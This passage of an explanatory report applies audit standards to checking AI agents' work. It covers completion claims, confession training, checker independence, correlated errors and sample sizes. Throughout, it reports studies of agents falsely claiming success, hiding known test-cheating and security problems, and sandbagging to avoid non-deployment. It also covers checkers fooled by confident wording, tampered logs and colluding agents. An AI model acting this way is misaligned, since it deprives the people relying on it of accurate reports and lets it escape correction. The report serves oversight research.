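For a claim to raise the probability that a review is complete from 32% to 95%, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 40. If agents made the claim in every complete run, they could make it in no more than about 2.5% of incomplete ones.

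Asking the agent again does not help much, because whatever led it to make a false claim the first time will usually lead it to repeat the claim. Five assurances in a row are therefore not independent, and applying the ratio of 1.9 to each of them would overstate the chance that the work was complete, putting it at 92%.

### Admissions

An agent's admissions of failure deserve more trust than its claims of success. *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

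Some false claims contradicted feedback the agent had already received. For example, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations checked out. One round earlier, a judge had given it 5 points out of 100 on both test cases and found no matching citations. In another report, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own notes recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the final version had done worse.

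The sample is small, but the difference is probably real. If the nine contradicted reports had been spread at random among the 61, all nine would have fallen among the 40 claims of completion only about 1.6% of the time. The 21 admissions were all accurate, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. An admission can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, an agent may disclose that 12 scans were unreadable but not that it only skimmed 200 other contracts.

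The difference probably exists because an agent gains little by inventing a failure. If training rewards work that looks finished, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, admitting a failure goes against that pressure, much like a manager's admission that sales fell. The difference could shrink if developers reward admissions directly, since a model might then add doubtful ones to be safe. A report with twenty minor reservations would be hard to use even if all were true.

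### What agents know but leave out

In several studies, agents often knew what had gone wrong but left it out of their reports, so asking them to admit problems may be worthwhile.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which an agent cheated by passing a test in a way that broke the written specification. In 454 of them (97%), the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 161, the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Two judge models found 259 reports that disclosed the conflict at least partly, but some of those mentioned the special behaviour without explaining that it violated the specification. How much agents disclosed varied widely by model.

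The gap was larger in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026). In module shadowing, a planted file has the same name as a code library that a program needs, so the program loads the file and runs its code. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. In some of those 13, the agent said the planted code had not run, but independent logs showed that it had.

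A direct question can bring out what a report omits. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-sol logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent had queried some data, then sent a broader query that never returned. The log ended with a user's question that only the broader query could answer. In 73 of 100 cases, the model answered from the first query's data without mentioning the gap. But when asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in the check. Every one of those logs had a gap, so this does not show how the model would answer when nothing was missing.

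Adding "Be honest in your response." to the request also reduced the number of answers that omitted the gap from 73 to 9. Most of the answers then included a caveat but still relied on the old data, so a reader who skipped the caveat would have gotten the wrong figure.

### Confessions

These studies relied on prompts. Developers can also train a model to report its own failures, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt. After a model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. It has three parts:

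- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and the score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test and admitted it would therefore keep whatever reward it got for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

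*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) gives reasons to expect honest confessions even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better strategy. In its confession, the model could deny the trick and again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. It could also admit the trick and show how it worked, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick is the better strategy.

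OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their length, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad letters. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these improved, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

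Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is apparently a share of all cases, not just of those with violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 11% of its violations.

The argument for honest confessions works less well when the model reports that nothing went wrong. A judge can check an admission by looking at the one thing the model admits, but checking a denial requires searching the whole answer for problems, which is as hard as judging the answer in the first place.

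OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and that its experiments were small. Most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. An agent that overlooks a change-of-control clause would not know it had anything to confess.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state that the behaviour had broken a particular instruction. When it had not misbehaved, training made little difference. Results worsened on one test, for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay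 under the limit. These were borderline cases, but intentions are one of the main things auditors need a representation letter for.

Barak and colleagues also note that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets without raising a problem nobody asked about. They see confessions as a complement to reading the model's reasoning, and in many of their tests a monitor did better with the reasoning than with the confession.

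Confession training adjusts the same model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains the honest reporter as a separate set of adjustments to the model, which is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model behaves on the task.

An AI agent's confession is like the representation letter a manager gives an auditor. In both, the party that did the work reports afterwards, at someone else's request, on whether it met each of its obligations. A manager who admits in the letter that some sales are missing may lose a bonus or a job, so the threat of liability has to outweigh that loss. Confession training instead removes the penalty for admitting a failure. But both documents contain only what their author knows and is willing to state, so a delegator who received a confession would have the same reasons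 as an auditor to keep checking.

### What a required statement can do

A delegator can ask an ordinary agent for a similar statement, but the model may not have had this training. Rocchia tested a version of this kind of request, in which the model had to answer the user's question and fill in a structured record in the same response. The record had a section for unresolved matters, where the model could list open items or declare that there were none.

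A query was still pending in every log, but the agent declared that nothing was open in 71 of the 100 records, and in 70 in a second run. Across both runs, it disclosed the pending query 59 times out of 200, compared with 11 times on a simpler form without the section.

Rocchia also ran the test on logs in which the query had returned, and the model declared that nothing was open in 99 of 100 records in the first run and all 100 in the second. The likelihood ratio of "nothing is open" is therefore about 1.4, even lower than the ceiling for a claim of a complete review. But the judge model found that none of those records stated a gap that did not exist, so a record that lists a gap is strong evidence that the gap exists.

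In the second run, Rocchia compared each record with its answer. All 30 records that stated the gap came with answers that also mentioned it, and none of the 70 answers that omitted it had a record that stated it. The structured record therefore disclosed nothing that a careful reader of the answer would have missed. The experiment used one model, one kind of task and invented logs, and Rocchia developed the form being tested. The experiment also did not test whether a statement requested after the answer, like a confession, would work better.

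A badly designed form can make agents more likely to conceal problems. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Agents that could not open the file containing the answer concealed this in 27.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. Instructions to report problems reduced concealment only a little, and strict output formats increased it. If a form accepts only an answer to a multiple-choice question, for example, an agent that couldn't open the file has nowhere to say so. The models were all released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

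### A short form of statement

These results suggest using a form that asks only about shortcomings, since claims of success add little and will be in the work report anyway. The form should ask the agent to name specific items, because a delegator can check a list of 12 files but not "some files". Nobody has tested whether the form below leads to better decisions.

| Question to the agent | Answer in the contract search | What to compare it with |
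|---|---|---|
| What did you not do, or do differently from the instruction? | I did not read 12 of the 1,000 contracts (list attached). I read 310 in full and searched the other 678 for key terms. I left out clauses that only forbid a transfer of the contract. | The transcript, and a few contracts that forbid a transfer |
| Which results did you not check? | I did not check whether the folder holds every contract. After sending the 37 notices, I did not look for any that bounced. | The list of suppliers the company pays, and the mail gateway's log |
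| What blocked you? List each file or tool call that returned an error or no result. | The text-recognition tool failed on the 12 scans. My request to the contracts database for later amendments never returned, so I worked without them. | The errors and unanswered calls in the transcript |

The agent should complete the form after its last action, because auditors date representation letters as close as possible to their own report. If it then does more work, such as rereading the scans, it should complete the form again.

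The answers change what the delegator checks first. Here the 678 contracts that the agent only searched matter more than the 310 it read, and the missing amendments, which the delegator might not have thought to ask about, could affect any of the 1,000. But the form does not shorten the rest of the check. A planned test of some of the 963 contracts without the clause should go ahead even if the agent's answers are reassuring.

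If the agent answers "none", the delegator can search the transcript for failed or unanswered calls, as Rocchia recommends for any declaration that nothing is open. If the agent leaves a question blank or answers a different one, the delegator can treat that like a manager's refusal and ask why. If the transcript shows that 20 scans failed instead of 12, the delegator should look into the other eight and put less trust in the agent's account of how it read the remaining contracts.

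## Using a second agent as the checker

Few delegators have time to read 963 contracts, so a second agent is an obvious checker. Auditors also use other people's work, and the standards limit how far they can rely on it.

### Rules on using other people's work

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls and records. An outside auditor can use their results, but internal auditors work for the company under audit. Under AS 2605, the PCAOB's standard on internal auditors, the outside auditor therefore assesses their competence and objectivity. To judge competence, the outside auditor looks at their training, experience, supervision and the quality of their paperwork. Objectivity depends largely on reporting lines. It helps if the head of internal audit can go straight to the board, and if the company stops internal auditors from auditing a department where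 they recently worked.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls, the auditor should not use the work of people who are low in either competence or objectivity, however strong they are in the other. ISA 610, the international standard on internal auditors, adds the condition that their work be systematic and disciplined.

AS 2605 limits how much an outside auditor can rely on even good internal audit work. The outside auditor must also test an important figure directly if it carries a high risk of error or takes a lot of discretion to judge. For a small, low-risk item, such as prepaid insurance, the internal auditors' work may be enough. The outside auditor must also test some of the internal auditors' work, by re-examining the same items or examining similar ones and comparing the results, and remains responsible for the audit opinion.

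A company may also hire a specialist, such as a property valuer, to produce a figure. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the data the company gave the specialist and to evaluate the specialist's assumptions and methods (AS 1105, Appendix A). Even a careful valuation of a building will be wrong if the company supplied the wrong floor area. Similarly, a checking agent that works from the first agent's extracts of the contracts can reason correctly and still miss a clause that the extracts left out.

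These rules assume that the checker and the people who did the work have separate minds. An internal auditor may feel pressure to agree with the finance director, but is unlikely to misread the same sentence in the same way. A second copy of the same AI model might repeat the first copy's misreading even with no pressure to agree.

### Three grades of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence on three scales from 0 to 3. The scales cover who controls the checker, which technical components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. These components include the model, the data used to train its behaviour, the tools, the safety filters and the computers it runs on.

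| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the checker shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or the people who run it | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting | The operator or the AI provider, which control the logs |
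| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service, since the model family, its maker and the tools differ | The provider, but only by inventing a record before it enters the log |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No AI model, and the checker gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who can defeat the protected hardware that produced the record |

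Evidence grade 2 requires digital signatures and a log that outsiders can monitor, so that any later change is visible. Grade 3 also requires the agent to run inside hardware that can prove which program produced each record. An ordinary harness transcript would get grade 1 if the agent can't edit it. A conclusion that rests on several records gets the grade of the weakest one.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the three protections. An inspector whom a regulator appoints still gets a 0 overall if they run the agent's own model on the agent's own reports. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap the second grade at 1 when a supplier won't disclose which model or tools it uses, and they require a named person to issue the final opinion.

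Suppose the delegator in the contract search gives the first agent's progress file to a second copy of the same model with the same tools. This check gets grades of 1, 0 and 0. Switching to another company's model would improve the second grade, but the overall grade would stay at 0 because the checker would still rely on the first agent's notes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the lowest grade is a crude summary. A 2 for control and a 2 for evidence measure different things and have no common unit. In their calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from catching nothing in the worst case to catching 51.6% of faults. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and a delegator would also learn more from the three than from the minimum.

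### What a record covers

A record can get the top evidence grade and still cover only part of what the checker needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite the example of Certisyn, a company that keeps hashes of the files at 3,413 public addresses. In 82 cases its software might have read only part of the file, and in 74 of those it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a truncated file is correct, but only for the part that the software read.

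The same thing could happen in the contract search if the agent's file reader returned only the first 20 pages of each document. A signed transcript would prove that the agent opened contract 512, but the change-of-control clause might be on page 30. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a separate statement of its scope, which covers:

- whether the reading finished
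- which set of items it was drawn from
- what was left out, and why

For the contract transcript, the statement might be that the tool cut off 140 files after 20 pages, that the files came from the shared folder, and that 12 scans were unreadable. If a record has no such statement, the checker should use that record only as evidence about the part the agent demonstrably read.

### When checkers miss the same things

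The formula for the chance that two checkers both miss a fault is:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second checkers miss the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means one checker missing the fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. If the two miss equally often, a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same faults.

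Suppose each checker misses 20% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. This could change the delegator's decision. Under the audit risk model, with the rate of incomplete reviews from OverclaimBench, the check could be allowed to miss at most about 7% of bad reports, a limit that only the independent checkers would meet.

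The formula also applies to an agent and its checker. Suppose the agent missed ten clauses, 20% of the total, and the checker would also miss 20% if it searched alone. If their errors were independent, the checker would find about eight of the ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it would find only about four, because the clauses the agent missed are more likely than the others to be hard for the checker.

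Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. When n checkers vote, and every pair has the same correlation, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of checkers | Worth at correlation 0 | Worth at correlation 0.39 | Worth at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.6 | 2 |

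The middle column is based on *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer.

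Kohli's judges were not checking agents' reports, and they included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Two current models reading contracts could be more or less correlated. The results are still a good reason not to count agreement among several models as several confirmations.

Instead of taking a vote among several checkers, a delegator can have a person look at anything that even one checker flags. The important number is then the chance that every checker misses the same fault. With more than two checkers, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine that chance. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models of how misses arise. In one, some faults are missed by every checker of a given type, and in the other, faults vary smoothly in difficulty. With a 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 between pairs, nine checkers would all miss a fault about 11% of the time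 under the first model and about 4% under the second. Telling the two models apart would take tests with at least three checkers.

Checkers can also make the same mistakes without sharing any components. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A lawyer and an AI model could likewise both miss a change-of-control right in a badly drafted definition on page 40.

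### The figure of 5.9%

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many faults an ordinary internal audit of an agent might catch. In their hypothetical example, an agent matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. An internal team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs, so the three grades are 1, 0 and 1. In their model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect.

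The calculation starts with two agents that each miss 10% of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that, for two agents from the same family, 90% of these misses have a cause that affects both, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, which comes to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%) of the faults the first agent missed.

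This is the result for two kinds of fault: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The result is zero when an operator rewrites the log afterwards or the two agents secretly cooperate. In the model, an auditor can detect these last two faults only if the records reveal tampering.

The 5.9% is calculated from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not measured by running agents and counting faults. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the shared causes from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. The model also leaves out any checking the human team does. It ignores false alarms too, so a checker that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score.

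Their other results depend on similar assumptions. They report that a checker from a different maker catches 50.9% of what the agent missed, compared with 9.9% for one from the same family. The first figure relies on Kohli's panel, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the step from judging sentences to auditing agents is untested. In their model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family does worse than an in-house team with different models, a fixed program and protected records. This gives a delegator choosing between an outside firm and a checker that uses a different model a reason to consider the second seriously, but not an estimate of how much better it would be.

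### Why model judges believed confident agents

A checker can also fail by believing what the agent says. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show that it did not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

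The first of Advani's two benchmarks, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Of its 9,876 runs, which came from eight model families, 1,730 failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 (36%) of those failures. The share was 45% for the airline, 47% for the shop and 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. That may have discouraged false claims, but with only one such setting and 15 cases, other differences between the tasks could explain the gap. The share also varied among models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

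The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents do chores in simulated apps for email, music and payments. When they finish, some of them write "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani looked at 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had a real choice between the two, and the agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of them. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

These percentages are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 6% of all tau2-bench runs, because most runs succeeded. Newer models may do better. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than its previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, which would be a weakness in a checker that has to decide whether an agent had permission to send 37 emails.

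Advani then tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could pick out the false successes in tau2-bench. He scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message. Giving that model the full task specification did not help.

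The judges relied on confident wording. When an agent ended with something like "your refund has been processed", they rated the task as more complete, whatever had happened. They were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. AppWorld had no closing messages, and there the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. When Advani told them that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change by only reading data, GPT-4o improved to 0.54, the best result on that benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

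Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained them on labelled runs to recognise the words, or on AppWorld the sequences of actions, that tend to accompany false success. One such sequence is several requests to read data and none to change it, followed by a claim of completion. On tasks outside the training data, the programs scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If a person could review only a tenth of the tau2-bench runs, the runs selected by the program would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

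The comparison on tau2-bench somewhat favours the simple program, because Advani labelled the false successes there by looking for certain phrases in the closing message, which a program that counts words can easily learn. The program still worked nearly as well without the closing message, and the AppWorld labels did not depend on wording. The practical limits are more serious. Half of the runs that the program flagged at that review rate were false alarms. A program trained on airline tasks scored under 0.7 on shop tasks, and vice versa. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

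Newer judges can do much better when they check each claim against the records, as FaithDetector does. Advani also recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system when the stakes are high. In the contract search, a checker that counts deliveries in the gateway's log doesn't rely on the agent's tone, unlike one that reads the report and decides whether it sounds complete, as Advani's judges did.

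### Reports that pass through several agents

An agent that gives parts of a task to subagents also receives reports from them, and it may pass those reports on unchecked. Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude Opus 5.

Suppose the contract agent divides the 1,000 contracts among four subagents. One of them finds 12 unreadable scans and says so, but the main agent omits this and reports that it has reviewed everything. Or the subagent falsely claims to have read all 250 of its contracts, and the main agent repeats the claim in good faith. The delegator sees the same sentence in both cases and needs the subagents' transcripts as well as the main agent's to find out where the error arose. Under AS 2605, an outside auditor similarly considers whether internal auditors' reports match the results of their work.

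Dividing the work also creates more opportunities for a false report. If each of the four subagents had a 10% chance of wrongly claiming to have finished, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be 34%. If the subagents tend to fail together, that chance is lower, but one false claim is then a strong reason to suspect the other three.

An agent may start its own checker and then report that "a second agent has verified the results". The delegator then has only the first agent's word for what the checker saw, was asked and concluded. As with an external confirmation, the delegator should start the checker, give it the original files and read its answer directly.

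### Choosing a checker for the contract search

Different checkers suit different claims, and the delegator can use several of them.

| Checker | What it shares with the agent | What it does well | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | The model, and usually the tools and files | Catching slips that vary from one run to the next, such as a skipped file | Clauses whose wording the model tends to misread |
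| A model from another company | Usually the tools and files | Finding some of the clauses that the first model misreads | Clauses that most models find hard, and contracts that are not in the folder |
| A fixed script | The files, if it reads the same copies | Counting opened files and comparing email addresses | Clauses that do not use the expected words |
| A person from the legal department | Perhaps the files | Deciding whether an unusual clause counts | Errors in contracts that there is no time to read |

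A script is the best checker for the emails because it can compare the 37 addresses in the signed contracts with the gateway's log and will give the same answer every time. A script doesn't share a model with the agent, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it can share a data source. If it reads the contracts through the same tool as the agent, which stops after 20 pages, it will miss the same clauses. The person who wrote the script may also have misunderstood the task in the same way as the person who instructed the agent.

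For the 963 contracts that supposedly lack the clause, a model from another company is a better checker than another copy of the first agent. It should receive the contracts and the agreed definition of a change-of-control clause, but not the first agent's report or list, because seeing them may lead it to go along with that agent's conclusions. The delegator can then compare the two lists and ask a lawyer to read the contracts on which they differ.

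Disagreements take time to check. If the second model wrongly flags 5% of the 963 contracts, the lawyer has about 48 extra contracts to read to find perhaps four to eight real clauses. That may be worthwhile before the sale of a company, but a checker that flagged 40% would save very little work. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to report both how often a checker raises a false alarm and how often it finds a real fault, wherever anyone has measured both.

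A delegator can measure both with contracts whose answers are already known, for example from an earlier review by the legal department. Suppose 40 of those contracts have the clause, and the agent and the checker each miss eight of them. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same contract only once or twice. If they both miss the same five, the correlation is about 0.5, and the checker catches only three of the agent's eight misses. Forty contracts give only a rough estimate, but none of the published figures cover this pair of models on this kind of document.

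## Testing a sample and deciding whether to accept the work

A second model will miss some clauses too, and nobody has time to read every contract, so the delegator has to stop checking and decide whether to accept the work. Auditors have rules for choosing which items to test and for judging what the results imply about the items they didn't test. They then issue one of four opinions, which also fit the decisions a delegator can make.

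### Choosing what to test

Under AS 1105, an auditor can test all items, specific items or a sample. Testing everything makes sense when there are only a few large items, when the risk is serious and there is no better option, or when a computer can test every item. In the contract search, a lawyer can read the 37 contracts on the agent's list, and a script can compare every line of the mail gateway's log with the addresses in those contracts.

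Auditors pick specific items because they are large, odd or of a kind that has gone wrong before. A delegator might pick the most valuable contracts, or the ones on which two models disagree. This finds errors efficiently, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project the results to the items they did not pick. Suppose the delegator reads 20 contracts with unusually long definitions, because a clause is easy to miss there, and finds two clauses that the agent missed. Applying that 10% rate to all 963 contracts would suggest 96 missed clauses, which is probably too high because the delegator chose contracts that were more likely to have errors. Projecting a clean result from 20 contracts with familiar suppliers would make missed clauses seem rarer than they are.

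Auditors can extend a sample's results to the untested items only if every item had a chance of being selected. The main rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2315* and in ISA 530 (the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530*, 2009, is a British edition). Both standards accept random samples and samples chosen by judgement without bias, but only random selection lets the auditor calculate the risk of a wrong conclusion.

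That risk takes two forms. If the sample looks worse than the whole set, the auditor does extra work, which will usually expose the mistake. If it looks better, the auditor approves something that is wrong, and this is the error auditors mainly worry about. They also make errors unrelated to sampling, such as overlooking a mistake in a document they have read, and a larger sample does not prevent these.

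### The size of a sample

Before drawing a sample, the checker chooses two numbers. One is the tolerable error rate, t, which is the highest share of wrong items that the checker is willing to accept. The other is the risk, r, of passing work that is worse than that. If a share t of the items is wrong, a randomly chosen item is right with probability 1 − t, and n such items are all right with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The sample is large enough when this probability is no more than r:

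(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ r

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − t), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(r) ÷ ln(1 − t)

With a risk r of 5% and a tolerable rate t of 5%, n is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or 58.4, so the checker must test 59 items and find no errors. The PCAOB's example is a sample of 60 with no errors. If t is 1%, n rises to 299. At 5% risk, n is approximately 3 ÷ t, which statisticians call the rule of three. The risk r can come from the audit risk model. At the 7.4% calculated earlier from the OverclaimBench rate, the sample would fall from 59 items to 51.

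| Tolerable error rate | Items needed with no errors, 5% risk | Items needed with no errors, 1% risk | Items needed if one error is allowed, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |

Finding one error in a sample of 59, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to about 7.8%. The best estimate of the rate is then 1.7%, but the checker can no longer rule out 5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding at most one error is (1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸, which falls to 5% only when p is about 7.8%.

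If a checker tests another 34 items whenever the first 59 contain one error, and accepts the work if those 34 are clean, bad work gets two chances to pass. This is true even though one error in 93 is within the limit. If the true error rate is 5%, the work passes on the first sample 4.8% of the time and after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the real risk of accepting it is about 7.5%. A two-stage plan is legitimate if the checker writes it down in advance and counts both chances.

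### Why 59 contracts are too few

A tolerable rate of 5% may be reasonable for a test of a routine control. For the 963 contracts that supposedly have no change-of-control clause, it would allow about 48 missed clauses, and the agent's list has 37. An agent that found 37 of 85 clauses could therefore meet the standard.

Lawyers who use AI to sort documents for lawsuits have the same problem with the documents it discards. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that discards 900,000 of a million documents. If 5% of the discarded documents are relevant, the software has missed 45,000 relevant documents and found 55,000, which is only 55% of the total. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

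Clauses are rare, so a delegator should set the tolerance as a number of missed clauses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out the exact limits for a pile of fixed size. If m of the 963 contracts have a clause that the agent missed, the chance that a random sample of n contracts contains none of them is a product of m fractions:

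(963 − n)/963 × (962 − n)/962 × …

For four missed clauses, this product first falls below 5% at n = 507. To rule out four or more, the delegator therefore has to read more than half the pile without finding one. The table applies the same calculation to other sample sizes. Its last column assumes that all 37 clauses on the agent's list are real.

| Contracts read, with no missed clause found | Missed clauses that could remain, at 5% risk | Smallest share of all clauses that the agent may have found |
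|---|---|---|
| 59 | 46 | 45% |
| 100 | 26 | 59% |
| 200 | 12 | 76% |
| 299 | 8 | 82% |
| 507 | 3 | 93% |
| 915 | 0 | 100% |

Choosing the contracts more cleverly can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if a method is valid wherever the missed items lie and nearly always passes a clean pile, the number of discarded items it must inspect is roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by m. For 963 contracts and four missed clauses, their lower bound is about 217 contracts on average, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. They also prove the earlier point that checking the agent's list puts no upper bound on how many items it missed.

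At 20 minutes each, a lawyer would need about 170 hours to read 507 contracts. It may cost far less to have a second model read all 963 and a lawyer read only the ones it flags, since the 48 or so false alarms estimated earlier would take the lawyer about 16 hours. The second search finds missed clauses so the company can act on them, while the sample puts an upper limit on how many there could be. A delegator who chooses the second search still has to estimate how many clauses both models missed.

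A small sample is better for detecting a bad search than for confirming a good one. If the agent missed 48 clauses, a sample of 59 contains at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it missed 12, as in the earlier example of a search that found 33 of 45 clauses, the sample contains none of them 47% of the time.

### What a clean sample adds

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how far a clean check should change someone's mind. Let p be the chance, before the check, that the work contains no errors, and q the chance that flawed work passes. After a pass, the chance that the work is sound is:

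p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

One test used sets of claims from FEVEROUS, a collection of statements that people have labelled as supported or not. Some sets were entirely correct and others contained two false or unsupported claims. A set passed if a simulated checker found no such claims among five chosen at random. When sets had ten claims, flawed ones passed 22% of the time, and a pass raised the chance that a set was sound from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, flawed sets passed 88% of the time, and a pass raised the chance only to 53%. The checker would have to look at 40 of the 80 claims for a pass to raise it to 80%. Real reports are messier than these sets, and the simulated checker never made a mistake, so a human checker would learn somewhat less from a pass.

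Sampling is close to its least effective when a list of 963 contracts has only a few missed clauses. Suppose the delegator starts with a 32% chance that the search is complete, the share of OverclaimBench runs in which agents touched every file, and that an incomplete search misses eight clauses. A sample of 59 contracts would then miss all eight about 60% of the time, so a clean sample raises the chance of a complete search to only 44%. A clean sample of 299 raises it to 90%.

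How sure the company needs to be that the work is sound depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak accept the work when the chance that it is sound is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of accepting good work and L is the loss from accepting bad work. If an undetected clause would cost the company nine times what it gains by finishing early, the threshold is 90%.

### Conditions for a valid sample

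These calculations hold only if the delegator draws and tests the sample properly. ISA 530 requires auditors to obtain evidence that the set they sample from is complete. The delegator should therefore number the contracts on the company's own list, rather than the files in the agent's folder, and use a random number generator to pick from them. If the delegator instead asks the agent for "a few representative examples", the agent hand-picks the work it will be tested on.

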